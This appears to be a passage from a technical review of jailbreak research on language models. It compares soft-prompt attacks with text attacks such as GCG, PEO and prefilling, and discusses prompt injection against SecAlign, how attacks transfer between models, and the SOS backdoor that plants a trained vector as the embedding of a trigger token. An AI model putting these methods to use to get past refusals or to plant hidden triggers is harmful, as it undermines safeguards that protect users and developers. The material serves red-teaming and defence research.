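Overfitting is harmless when the only aim is to reproduce one known text. Kuratov and colleagues found that the amount of text the vectors could hold grew almost in proportion to their number. In Pythia-160M, it rose from 80 tokens with one vector to 2,016 with 32, when the vectors and text together filled the model's context of 2,048 positions.

In data extraction, the attacker supplies the start of a passage from the model's training data and tries to make the model recite the rest. The gains from a longer prefix level off in this setting. *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning* (2023) found that extraction improved up to about 100 vectors and then hardly changed. In *Unlocking Memorization in Large Language Models with Dynamic Soft Prompting* (2024), which generates a different soft prompt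 for each passage, the gains tended to stop at around 50 to 75 vectors. *CoSPED* (2025) also found little benefit beyond 100. Going from 20 vectors to 100 raised extraction by 8.8%, while supplying 100 tokens of the original passage instead of 50 raised it by 23.8%.

The pattern was different when the aim was to recover particular entities rather than whole passages. *Quantifying and Analyzing Entity-level Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) got its best results with 5 to 10 vectors. Longer soft prompts did worse, though performance partly recovered with very long ones. The paper suggests that the information is already in the weights, so a short soft prompt is enough to extract it, while a long one learns relationships between the prompted entities.

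Soft prompts used for defence can also be too long. *The Safety Reminder* (2025) trained soft prompts that make LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, refuse harmful requests. As the prompts got longer, protection improved and then worsened, while the model's usefulness on ordinary tasks gradually declined.

For text attacks, the best length depends on the target model. *LARGO* (2025) trains vectors and then converts them into text. Its success rate on Llama 2 rose from 13% with 50 tokens to 65% with 300. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) found that 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the model used in the search, but 5 to 20 worked better on other models. The paper again attributes this to overfitting, in this case to quirks of the first model.

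### What else changes with length

Adding vectors adds both trained numbers and positions. More numbers make it easier to fit the training requests, which raises the curve for those requests and can lower it for new ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that more positions take attention away from the request, which can make long soft prompts work less well on both training and new requests. An experimenter could separate the two effects by training only some of the numbers in each vector, since dimensions and positions are interchangeable under Fort's law.

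The magnitude of the trained vectors matters too. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), an OpenAI study, the vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the magnitude of ordinary embeddings. Success then quickly approached 100% as the researchers added vectors, which hides any further effect of prefix length.

Giving every soft prompt the same number of steps doesn't train them all equally. In the update that Schwinn and colleagues used, every number moves by α at each step, so for small steps the loss falls by about

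α × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g<sub>k</sub>|)

where the *g* values are the gradients of the *k* trained numbers. With 20 vectors, the sum has 20 times as many terms as with one. If the gradients are of similar size, the long soft prompt learns much faster and may reach the point of overtraining sooner. This would lower its success at the final step, though not its success at any step. Nordby saw the opposite problem, with longer soft prompts sometimes needing more steps than they got. That also lowers the curve at the long end, but for lack of training. Short soft prompts can suffer from too few steps as well. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), allowing 10,000 steps made one or two vectors enough where the attack had previously needed several.

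The curve for new requests depends on how many requests the soft prompt was trained on. When there are only a few, extra vectors can fit their peculiarities, so the curve bends downward. This becomes harder as more requests are added, and the curve should then flatten or rise. Yu and colleagues' generalisation proof for text prompts is consistent with this.

Starting values probably matter more for long soft prompts than for short ones. A row of 20 exclamation marks may disturb a model more than a single one. Schwinn and colleagues found no considerable effect of the starting values in early tests, but later had trouble with repeated characters on the models with circuit breaking. Such trouble would lower the curve at longer lengths, though starting from a passage of persuasive text could raise it there, because a longer soft prompt has room for more of the passage.

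The effect of position is harder to predict. Vectors after the request can attend to it, but a long row of them also separates the request from the reply. With text attacks, the better position depends on the model. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) ran GCG with the tokens before and after the request. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the success rates were 60% before and 45% after, while on Llama-2-7B-Chat they were 35% and 40%. *SlotGCG* (2026) inserted five tokens at every possible position inside 50 requests. Length curves for vectors before and after the request therefore can't be compared directly.

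### A sweep that would separate capacity from overfitting

A better experiment would use the same model, position and judge throughout, and split the requests into separate sets for training, choosing when to stop, and final testing. The experimenter would train soft prompts of perhaps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 vectors, tune the step size for each length, and continue until the training loss stopped falling. Several runs per length would show how much the results vary by chance. The experimenter would then repeat everything with, say, 25, 100 and 400 training requests, and limit the size of the vectors so that a single one couldn't dominate.

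If short soft prompts lack capacity, they will do badly on the training requests even after long training, and adding vectors will improve results on new requests too. If long soft prompts overfit, they will do well on the training requests but badly in the final test, and the gap will shrink as the number of training requests grows. If the training loss itself gets worse with length, the optimiser is failing. A low training loss with poor replies to the same requests would show that the agreeable opening is a poor training target.

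None of the published sweeps does all of this. Kuratov and colleagues measured capacity well, but their task did not require the vectors to generalise. Schwinn and colleagues compared results on training requests and new ones at three lengths, but they reported results for the final vectors instead of using separate requests to choose when to stop training. Nordby tested on unseen data but used the same number of training steps for every length and stopped most runs early.

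OpenAI's study comes closest to showing how prefix length changes the result. It attacked reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on problems such as multiplying two numbers. The researchers placed trained vectors in a section of the input that the model was told to ignore, and trained them to make the model give the correct answer plus one. They tested the vectors on new problems, used a small separate set to choose the training step, and in one version limited the vectors' magnitude to that of ordinary embeddings. More vectors made the attack stronger, and with enough of them it still worked well at the longest thinking times tested. However, training was somewhat unstable, and the study did not vary the number of training problems. It also measured whether a model follows instructions hidden in its input, which is closer to prompt injection than to a jailbreak.

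Few studies have compared prefix lengths on recent instruction-following models. *Memorilla* (2026), a memory system that passes stored information to Qwen3-4B-Instruct as vectors, compared 16 vectors with 128. Four of eight test scores moved by less than a point, and two others fell. But that system trains its vectors to carry information about documents, not to overcome refusals. Jailbreak results at different lengths come mainly from Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral, all released in 2023, so they can't show how many vectors a current chat model would need.

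## Soft prompts against text attacks and prompt injection

Like soft prompt attacks, most automated text attacks try to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, and they often use a similar number of token positions. But a text attack has to swap one whole token for another, while the numbers in a soft prompt can change by any amount. If text attacks fail more often, it could be because swapping tokens is a less effective way to search, rather than because no suitable text exists.

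### How GCG chooses a swap

GCG starts with a row of placeholder tokens after the request, usually exclamation marks, and replaces one of them at each step. Zou and colleagues used 20 tokens and 500 steps. A step works like this:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at each of the 20 positions.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how every token in the vocabulary would change the loss at that position, and keep the 256 most promising.
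3. Pick 512 of the resulting 5,120 swaps at random and run the model on each to find its real loss.
4. Make the swap with the lowest real loss.

With a 20-token suffix and Llama-2-7B-Chat's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, GCG has 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible swaps at each step, and it tests fewer than one in a thousand of them. Because it changes one token at a time, it can miss a pair of swaps that would help only together. For a universal attack, which uses the same suffix on many requests, GCG adds up the gradients and losses over several requests. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding another whenever the suffix worked on all the earlier ones.

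### Why swapping is harder than moving

The estimate in step 2 assumes that the loss changes in a straight line:

change in loss ≈ g · (eⱼ − e₀)

Here g is the gradient, e₀ is the embedding of the current token, and eⱼ is the embedding of a possible replacement. The estimate is accurate for small changes in the embedding, but other tokens' embeddings are rarely that close to e₀.

In an invented example, an embedding is a single number *v*, the loss is (v − 1)², and the vocabulary has three tokens, at 0, 0.6 and 3. The current token is at 0, where the loss is 1 and the gradient is −2. Multiplying the gradient by the distance to each token gives an estimated fall in loss of 1.2 for the second token and 6 for the third. The loss actually falls to 0.16 at the second and rises to 4 at the third, so ranking the swaps by this estimate puts the worse one first. An attacker with a soft prompt can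 take small steps towards 1, computing a new gradient each time, until the loss is almost zero.

*Faster-GCG* (Li, Li et al., 2024) measured the problem on a real model with a one-token suffix. It compared the gradient's ranking of its top 64 tokens with their ranking by actual loss. The agreement was 0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The gradient may still separate these 64 tokens from the rest of the vocabulary, but it is almost no help in choosing among them. Adding a penalty for distance from the current token raised the agreement to 0.285.

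Training a soft prompt and then rounding each vector to the nearest token doesn't avoid the difficulty. In the example, a vector that has moved from 0 to 0.2 has lowered the loss to 0.64, but the nearest token is still the one at 0, so rounding brings the loss back to 1. In general, if training moves a vector by *d* from the token it started at, rounding gives a different token *j* only if

d · (eⱼ − e₀) > |eⱼ − e₀|² / 2

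To become closer to another token, the vector has to move more than halfway towards it, measured along the line between the two. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector can move a long way without doing this, because most directions don't lead towards any token. This is why Dubey and colleagues could add random noise twice as long as the embeddings without changing the text. When a vector ends up closer to a new token, the loss at that token can still differ considerably from the loss at the vector.

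### The 2023 results

Two earlier methods also trained continuous values and converted them to tokens. PEZ rounds its vectors to real tokens before computing each gradient, and GBDA trains a probability for every token at every position. Zou and colleagues tested whether each method could make a model output each of 100 harmful strings exactly. PEZ and GBDA never succeeded on either Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B-Chat, while GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings with Vicuna and 57% with Llama-2.

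The budgets were not equal. PEZ and GBDA worked on 16 candidates at a time for 500 steps, or 8,000 gradient calculations, while GCG made 256,000 loss evaluations. The comparison with AutoPrompt is fairer, because it had the same budget as GCG and works in nearly the same way, except that it chooses one position in advance and tests swaps only there, while GCG tests swaps at all positions. AutoPrompt scored 25% and 3%. A small change in the search procedure therefore made a large difference with the same models and available text.

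The jailbreak results give more direct evidence that the search was at fault. The table shows the percentage of requests for which GCG and AutoPrompt got the model to make a reasonable attempt to comply.

| Attack | Vicuna, GCG | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Llama-2, GCG | Llama-2, AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 99 | 95 | 56 | 45 |
| Universal, 25 training requests | 100 | 96 | 88 | 36 |
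| Universal, 100 new requests | 98 | 98 | 84 | 35 |

On Llama-2, GCG succeeded on 56% of requests when it searched for a separate suffix for each one. A single universal suffix succeeded on 84% of requests outside its training set. The two tests used different requests, but if the universal suffix had also succeeded on 84 of the 100 requests in the individual test, it would have worked on at least 28 of the 44 on which the individual search failed. That would mean that working suffixes of the same length existed for those requests and the individual search missed them. Training on many requests may have steered the search away from suffixes that lower the loss in ways specific to one request.

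### Text attacks on newer models

The current version of *Faster-GCG* tests models released up to February 2026. Besides the distance penalty, its method chooses higher-ranked swaps more often and never tests the same suffix twice, whereas GCG repeated suffixes about 6% of the time. A variant called Faster-GCG++ uses 40 tokens instead of 20 and puts them before the request. The paper also tests two rewriting attacks that don't use gradients: PAIR, and PAP, which uses persuasion techniques. The table gives success rates on 100 requests from JailbreakBench.

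| Model | GCG | Faster-GCG | Faster-GCG++ | PAIR | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (2023) | 58.2 | 66.0 | 71.4 | 42.9 | 26.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 64.5 | 67.1 | 68.6 | 85.0 | 89.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B (2025) | 80.6 | 81.4 | 84.2 | 96.8 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 47.7 | 54.2 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (2026) | 77.9 | 78.7 | 88.7 | 47.0 | 42.8 |

These figures are average harmfulness scores from 0 to 100, not the percentage of requests on which an attack succeeded. Each gradient attack's score uses the best result from ten suffixes. For each model, at least one text attack scored 71 or higher. The best attack varied by model, so a low score for GCG alone is poor evidence that a model resists text attacks.

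The GCG column uses 32,000 evaluations per request, which took 7 minutes for Llama-2 on one consumer graphics card. The original budget of 256,000 evaluations took 49 minutes and raised GCG's score from 58.2% to 65.5%. Faster-GCG reached 66.0% with the smaller budget and only 67.2% with the larger one.

That plateau on Llama-2 came from the search getting stuck, not from a limit on what 20 tokens can do. The same search reached 91.7% with 20 tokens and the smaller budget when it started from a previously optimised suffix and used a slightly different target. On Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, the same changes lowered the score.

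Qwen3.5-4B can also write out its reasoning before it answers. With reasoning switched on, the target was for the model to end its reasoning immediately and begin its answer agreeably. The score for Faster-GCG++ fell from 88.7% to 37.4%. The loss stayed about three times as high as with reasoning off, so the search ended further from its target, but the test can't show whether better text existed. The test also didn't include soft prompts, which might have been affected in the same way.

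Text attacks can read like natural text. In *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025) built suffixes one token at a time, keeping only tokens to which the model gave a high probability. If each token must have a probability above 5%, for example, each position has fewer than 20 candidates. The search accepts any reply that a classifier labels harmful, so the reply doesn't need to start with particular words. The attack succeeded on an average of 89.4% of HarmBench requests across 18 open models, and on 100% for 11 of those models.

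The average overstates the attack's strength, because many of these models had little safety training. Plain requests with no attack succeeded 43.4% of the time. On Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, where plain requests succeeded less than 2% of the time, the attack succeeded 30.3% and 45.0% of the time. The search also stops when HarmBench's classifier flags a reply, and the same classifier is HarmBench's standard judge, so replies it flags by mistake count as successes.

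The attack can be fast on a weakly defended model. In a separate test on Vicuna-7B, 15 seconds of computing per request raised the success rate from 5.4% for plain requests to 95.8%. A soft prompt takes one or two seconds, so the difference in computing time may matter little to someone attacking such a model.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison between a soft prompt and a text attack uses the same model, requests, target reply and judge. Both attacks should also get the same number of positions in the same place, the same amount of compute and the same number of attempts. The chat template has to match too, because a missing system message or turn marker could weaken refusals even without an attack.

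Schwinn and colleagues claim that soft prompts are about ten thousand times faster than text attacks. Since their attack took just over a second, a text attack would have to take three or four hours to give that ratio. Against the fastest text attack in their study, the ratio is closer to 150. Both ratios compare running times, not how often the attacks succeed with equal computing. Testing that would require plotting success against the number of passes through the model for each method, and supplying the text attacks with the agreeable opening that the soft prompts were given.

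Fort compared vectors with replaced tokens using the same model and the same kind of target, but the single-pass text search was weaker than GCG.

Li and colleagues came closer to a fair test of jailbreaks. They compared soft prompts with two text attacks, GCG and BEAST, using the same models, requests, sampling settings and two judges. BEAST builds a suffix by beam search. The table shows the percentage of replies that both judges rated harmful, with AdvBench first and HarmBench second. PEO is the team's own method, Prompt Embedding Optimization.

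| Model | PEO | Soft prompt | GCG | BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 78.7 / 49.7 | 46.2 / 33.4 | 29.0 / 21.9 | 24.6 / 43.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 71.7 / 45.6 | 49.2 / 39.4 | 37.5 / 26.3 | 5.6 / 8.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 72.7 / 37.5 | 18.3 / 24.1 | 8.5 / 6.9 | 4.6 / 12.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 75.6 / 50.0 | 18.1 / 16.9 | 23.5 / 19.4 | 15.2 / 16.9 |

Soft prompts beat GCG by 10 to 17 percentage points on the first three models. GCG was slightly ahead on Llama-3.2, but the margins of error overlap. BEAST beat soft prompts by 10 points on one combination, Vicuna with HarmBench. If soft prompts could do something essential that text can't, their lead should be larger and more consistent.

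However, Li and colleagues don't report how many steps or positions the soft prompts and text attacks used. Choices like these can change scores by more than the differences in the table. On AdvBench requests, *Faster-GCG* reports a GCG score of 49.1% for Qwen3-4B, compared with 8.5% here for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B. The two papers used different scoring, different numbers of attempts and possibly different releases of the model. Together, these differences changed the score for the same attack by about 40 points, four times the lead that soft prompts have over GCG on that model.

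### Training the request's own embeddings

In PEO, the attacker adds nothing to the request. Li and colleagues start from the embeddings of the text as written and train them for 100 steps towards the agreeable opening. A small penalty discourages them from moving far:

L = cross-entropy of the target + 0.0001 × |E − E₀|²

E₀ denotes the original embeddings and E the trained ones. If the reply still contains a refusal phrase, the attack restarts from E₀ with a longer target, which adds the beginning of a list or a heading after the agreeable opening. Each request gets up to four rounds.

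The trained embeddings still rounded to the original text, but the rounding condition above shows that this doesn't prove the changes were small. Li and colleagues' settings allow each number to move by about 0.03 in a round, nearly four times the size of a typical number in a Llama-3.1-8B embedding. The replies are better evidence that the embeddings kept the request's meaning. Across both collections, the judges agreed that 63.6% of the replies were harmful answers to the original request, and another 3.4% were recognisable refusals of it. In 19.0% of cases the reply contained none of the refusal phrases but was harmless, often because it had drifted from the request.

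PEO's lead over ordinary soft prompts doesn't show that changing the request works better than adding vectors after it. PEO has more rounds and trains every position in the formatted prompt, including the chat template's markers. Someone typing into a chat window can't alter those markers, and a soft prompt placed after the request doesn't change them. A better comparison would train only the request's own tokens and give the added vectors the same number of positions and rounds.

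On HarmBench, PEO failed on all four models for 36.2% of requests, far more than the 8.7% that would be expected if each model's failures were independent. On AdvBench, it failed on all four for 4.6% of requests. These are small models, and they may have lacked the information needed to answer some requests in a way the judges would count as harmful, a limit that applies to text prompts and soft prompts alike.

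### Learned prefixes and ordinary phrases

Logic puzzles avoid the trouble with judges because each has one correct answer. Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, used syllogisms such as "All R are Q, all Q are P, therefore all R are P", which is valid. Chen trained prefixes of 8 or 16 vectors, placed before the question, to make models call valid arguments invalid. A second task was to make models say that contradictory statements could all be true together.

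The tests used logical forms that had not appeared in training. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the learned prefixes reversed between 72% and 90% of the answers the model had previously got right, depending on the task and wording. For comparison, Chen searched a bank of neutral phrases of unrelated words and selected those that worked best on a separate set of questions. The selected phrases reversed up to 12.5% of answers on that set but none on the test questions.

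This comparison favors the vectors, because gradient descent had shaped them, while the phrases came from a fixed list. As a third condition, Chen generated 1,000 random vector prefixes, as large as the learned ones, and kept the best 20 for each task. On the test questions, these reversed 2.3% of answers in one task and 13.9% in the other. Untrained vectors therefore did little better than untrained text, so most of the learned prefixes' advantage must have come from training.

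The learned prefixes mostly made the model favour one answer. Only 24 of the 256 logical forms are valid, so a model that always answers "invalid" makes every targeted error and gets all the other questions right. Chen found that adding a fixed bonus of 2 to the score for "invalid" had a similar effect, reversing 78.3% of the targeted answers without a prefix. Prefixes that Chen trained in the opposite direction, towards "valid", reversed only 31% to 40% of answers on the same model.

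Chen's study found that neutral words don't disturb the model's logic, but it didn't test text written or optimised to bias the model's answers. A sentence telling the model to answer "invalid", or a suffix found by GCG, might produce the same bias.

### Prompt injection

The prompts in Chen's study also told the model that any text before the instructions was untrusted and must be ignored. The learned prefixes worked anyway, which makes the experiment similar to prompt injection.

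*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) tested injection directly, but only with text. In its example, the system's designer asks for a Python function, and the data field says the function should check whether a number is prime. The attacker then uses the same field to ask whether dinosaurs exist. The injection succeeds if the model answers that question instead of writing the function.

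The simplest injections are handwritten. Some contain only the new instruction, while others add a command to ignore what came before, or a fake answer to the first task so that the new instruction looks like the next task. The researchers adapted GCG by putting its suffix after the injected instruction and changing the target to a reply that carries out that instruction. The attack took over 30 minutes per example. They also tested AdvPrompter, which trains a second language model to write suffixes, and NeuralExec, which optimises one piece of text before the injected instruction and another after it, so that the pair works with many instructions.

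SecAlign is a defence that trains the model on pairs of replies to the same injected prompt, so that it prefers the reply to the designer's instruction over the reply to the attacker's. All the handwritten injections failed against models trained this way. Optimised injections mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the strongest attack reached 8% on Llama3-8B-Instruct. Optimised attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time against earlier defences. Optimised text is much stronger than handwritten text in this setting, so a defence that stops only handwritten injections may give false reassurance.

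The 8% does not show whether the limit is expressivity or search difficulty. SecAlign may have removed nearly all the text that would work, or it may have made such text harder to find. A soft prompt in the same positions as the GCG suffix, with the same target, would help to separate these explanations, though it would not be a practical attack. If it also failed, text would be unlikely to succeed. If it succeeded, the model could still obey the injection, and it would be worth searching harder for text that works.

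OpenAI's arithmetic experiments are also closely related, but like Chen's syllogism experiments, they changed the answer to a fixed question rather than making a model carry out a new instruction. Jailbreak success rates aren't a substitute either, because an injection like the dinosaur question doesn't involve refusals.

### Writing the start of the reply

Someone who runs a model on their own machine can also write the first words of its reply, which is called prefilling. The attacker places an opening that agrees to the request straight after the chat template's marker for the start of the model's turn, and the model continues from there. Prefilling is a text attack, because every token comes from the vocabulary, and it requires no search. In Qi and colleagues' tests, it succeeded more than half the time once the supplied opening was long enough.

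The same words have much less effect in the user's turn. When Zou and colleagues added an instruction to start the reply with "Sure, here's" to 388 requests, the success rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on GPT-3.5 and from 8.0% to 13.1% on GPT-4, and stayed at zero on two Claude models. Qi and colleagues tested different models, so the comparison is loose, but the reason for a difference is clear enough. A model can refuse an instruction to begin agreeably, whereas a prefilled opening puts it past the point where it would normally refuse.

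Studies of text attacks usually forbid prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. *Faster-GCG*, for example, lets the attacker write only in the user's turn. This restriction makes sense for a chatbot that people reach through a website, but less sense for soft prompts, because anyone who can feed vectors into a model can also prefill its reply. Prefilling is the easiest alternative to a soft prompt for them, so a study of soft prompts should report how often prefilling alone succeeds on the same requests.

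### Whether suitable text exists

A soft prompt can produce more distinct outputs than a text prompt of the same length, as Fort's random targets and the exhaustive search over coin flips confirm. In PEO, vectors can also change a model's answer without changing the wording. Neither result shows that a jailbreak requires vectors, since a text attacker can use more tokens or different words.

For jailbreaks, the stronger claim that no text would work is wrong for most of the requests and models in these tests, because some text attack did work. Where soft prompts succeeded and text attacks failed, the failure doesn't prove that no working text exists, because NP-hardness means such text can be very hard to find in the worst case. It would be useful to know whether these failures persist as text attacks improve.

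Many text attacks that first failed have since succeeded with improved searches, as on Llama-2 and Qwen3-4B. Lian and colleagues report 45% success on Llama 3.1 8B with their standard budget and over 80% with more attempts. If their classifier was right, working text existed for nearly two thirds of the requests that failed at the standard budget. They stopped because of the cost of computing, before the success rate had peaked.

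## Whether a trained prefix works on other models and who could use one

An attacker can send a text jailbreak found on one model to any other, and it sometimes works. In *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak methods, the text attack that transferred best had an average success rate of about 43% on other models. An attacker can also move a soft prompt to another model if both have embeddings of the same width, but it usually stops working. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, the October 2025 study that found soft prompt training so sensitive to randomness, measured this and offered an explanation.

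### Eighty vectors moved to other models

The study grouped eight open models by embedding size. Two had embeddings of 2,048 numbers, three had 4,096 and three had 5,120. The middle group contained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. For each model, the researchers placed 80 vectors before requests from AdvBench and trained them to make AdvBench's target replies probable. They then fed the same vectors, unchanged, to the other models in the group, along with requests left out of the training. This allows 14 combinations of source and target model.

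They scored the results by the loss on the target reply and by a rating from 1 to 5 from GPT-4.1-mini, which gave high ratings only to replies that were both harmful and helpful. They averaged five ratings and subtracted the attacked model's score without the attack, so a soft prompt got no credit for harmful replies the model would have given anyway.

Soft prompts that worked on the model they were trained on almost never worked on another. Some of the successful replies didn't begin with "Sure", so the soft prompts had done more than force a particular opening.

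Many soft prompts failed even on the model they were trained on, so testing them on other models couldn't show whether a successful attack transfers. This left fewer informative tests than the design suggests, and the researchers acknowledge that it limits their conclusions about language models. They also used only one prefix length, 80 vectors. In a model whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers each, that is 327,680 numbers, all fitted to that model. A shorter soft prompt might transfer better.

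### The same function in different coordinates

Two models can behave identically and still respond differently to the same vector. In an invented example, model A turns each request into two internal numbers and complies if the second is positive. One request gives (2, −1), so A refuses. An attacker adds the vector (0, 3), which changes the numbers to (2, 2), so A complies.

Model B does the same calculation with its coordinates rotated by a quarter turn, so that A's (x, y) becomes (−y, x). It complies if the first number is negative. The same request gives (1, 2) in model B, so B refuses, as A does. The two models make the same decision on every request. But adding (0, 3) in model B gives (1, 5), and B still refuses, because the vector changed only the second number, which has no effect on B's decision.

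Suppose the attacker rewords the request instead, and the new wording gives (2, 2) in A and (−2, 2) in B, so both models comply. Each model converts the text into its own coordinates, whereas the vector enters both models unchanged.

The study proves a general version for models that compute a score w · φ(x) from *H* internal numbers φ(x). The most effective vector of a given length points in the direction of *w*. If a second model is the same except for a random rotation *Q*, the fraction of the effect that remains is

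R = (w · Qw) / |w|²

This fraction averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√H, which is 1/64, or about 1.6%, for a vector of 4,096 numbers. The vector is equally likely to make the second model more or less compliant. By the study's bound, the probability that the effect is at least a tenth as strong, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

The theorem shows that two models can behave alike without being vulnerable to the same vectors. It doesn't predict how often transfer will fail in practice, because real language models aren't linear and separately trained ones differ by much more than a rotation.

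The theorem also makes text look more reliable than it is, since it assumes that the two models respond identically to every text. Any text can be entered into the second model, but its effect depends on how that model processes it. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, 2026) reports that jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona transferred far more often than those that hide the request in a cipher, and attributes the transfer of text jailbreaks to similarity between the models' internal representations.

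### Tests with images

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* also tested image classifiers. When the researchers altered the pixels, the attack worked about as well or slightly less well on other classifiers. When they altered the numbers inside a layer, the attack succeeded on the original classifier but not on others with the same architecture.

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input. In a common design, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a trained component called a projector converts these into vectors of the same width as the token embeddings. The language model then processes them alongside the text. Each model has its own projector, so two language models can receive very different vectors for the same picture.

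This would explain a result that had puzzled the researchers. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) tried to make pictures that would jailbreak several models at once, but the pictures almost never transferred. The team tested over 40 models, according to a workshop version of the paper, *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?*

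Text suffixes did transfer between vision-language models. The October 2025 study used GCG to train a suffix on each of eight pairs of these models, then tried each suffix on 14 others. All eight suffixes worked on at least some of them. Vision-language models therefore have some weaknesses in common, so the problem must have another cause.

### When transfer returned

Soft prompts transferred between closely related models. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three different datasets for up to 800 steps and saved a copy every 200 steps, which gave 13 models including the original. Soft prompts trained on one of these models consistently worked on others, often just as well.

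The researchers compared the directions of the models' internal vectors using cosine similarity, which was above 0.9 for any two of the related models and below 0.05 for models from different developers. They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the vectors for 100 texts are arranged relative to one another, so rotating all of them together doesn't change it. CKA was above 0.99 for the related models and between about 0.4 and 0.99 for the unrelated ones.

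Some unrelated models therefore arranged the texts in nearly the same way but in different directions, as the rotation argument predicts. However, the paper's formula doesn't subtract the average vector first, so a large component common to all the texts could inflate the CKA scores. The related models also had nearly identical weights, so the experiment doesn't prove that similar directions alone were responsible. The 2025 paper calls alignment one sufficient condition and says there may be others. A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, calls it "the key mechanism", but the experiment with related models can't establish that.

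Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar exception for pictures. Their abstract, on the website of the AI safety research programme MATS, reports partial transfer between models that started from the same weights but had slightly different image training, and between saved copies of one model. Attacking a group of very similar models at once made the pictures work better on a related target.

An earlier study tested transfer between related language models. Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024), in *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, trained a single vector to jailbreak Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned version of the original Llama. They trained another on Llama 2 and a third on both models together. The table gives the number of successes in 100 requests.

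| Trained on | Vicuna-7B | Llama | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96 | 96 | 1 |
| Llama 2 | 4 | 10 | 60 |
| Both | 95 | 98 | 11 |

The vector may not have caused the 96 successes on Llama, because the original Llama was a base model without refusal training, and the paper doesn't report how it responded without the vector. Better evidence of transfer comes from another vector, which Yang and colleagues trained to make Vicuna-7B output a fixed sentence. The replies' overlap with that sentence, where 1 means identical text, was 0.889 on Llama and 0.014 on Llama 2. Llama is unlikely to have produced that sentence by chance. But a vector that made Vicuna-7B write like a pirate succeeded only 6 times in 100 on Llama, so vectors don't always transfer even between closely related models.

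Training on both models did not solve the problem either. It lowered success on Llama 2, one of the two training models, from 60 to 11. A single vector may not have been enough for both models, or the ten passes through the training data may have been too few.

### Converting a soft prompt for another model

Experiments on ordinary tasks suggest that an attacker could do better than copying the vectors unchanged. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) found that copied vectors transferred extremely poorly on such tasks too, even between models with 768-number embeddings. They transferred better when a small model had been trained to imitate a larger one, probably because the small model's embeddings had started as copies of the larger one's.

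Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, successfully projected soft prompts into the vector space of a different model. *Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts* (2022) used only the two models' token embeddings to convert prompts for use when a developer updates a model. *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) transferred prompts through a shared relative space and found that using several source models helped.

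A soft prompt may work on a newer version of its model without conversion. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained between one and three vectors to improve Qwen3-VL-8B's detection of objects in pictures, then loaded them unchanged into Qwen3.5-9B. The newer model's average accuracy score rose from 9.9 to 10.7 out of 100, compared with 14.7 for the same vectors on their original model. The vectors helped the newer model on 13 of the 20 sets of pictures and hurt it on seven. The researchers also had the original model describe the vectors' effect in words. On the newer model, the vectors scored higher than this text on 18 of the 20 sets, so text isn't always the better way to transfer a soft prompt's effect.

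No one has shown that any of these methods can transfer a jailbreak, and most of them would be hard to use on a closed model. A conversion built from token embeddings requires the target model's embeddings. Someone who has those usually has the rest of the weights too, and can train a new soft prompt in seconds.

### Who can supply vectors

Even a soft prompt that works on the target model is useless without a way to get it in. There are four main routes.

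| Who | How the vectors reach the model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone running a downloaded model | Directly, in place of token embeddings | Demonstrated |
| Someone distributing a modified model | As the embedding of a trigger token | Demonstrated in experiments |
| Someone supplying a picture | Through the image encoder and projector | Demonstrated, mainly on open models |
| Someone who can write to a store of embeddings | From the store, without becoming text | Argued, not tested |

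Anyone running a downloaded model can follow Schwinn and colleagues' procedure. This adds little danger, since they could already fine-tune the model or write the start of its reply.

Soft prompts don't change the model's weights, which is sometimes an advantage. In *Your Model Already Knows*, the LoRA setting that matched the soft prompts at detecting objects lost 35% of the model's accuracy on general questions about pictures. The soft prompts caused no loss because the researchers removed them before asking those questions. This advantage matters little to an attacker, who can usually detach a LoRA correction too, or keep a second copy of the model.

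### Trigger tokens in a model file

SOS, an attack by Yang and colleagues, lets people use a trained vector by typing. The attacker trains the vector on ten requests, placing it after each one, and then overwrites one row of the model's embedding table with it. If the row belongs to the token "é", anyone who types "é" after a request supplies the vector. The attacker can also add a new token to the vocabulary, such as "Thx! :D". The rest of the model stays the same, so the model behaves normally until the chosen token appears.

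The table shows how many of 100 new requests succeeded with one trained vector and with a universal GCG suffix.

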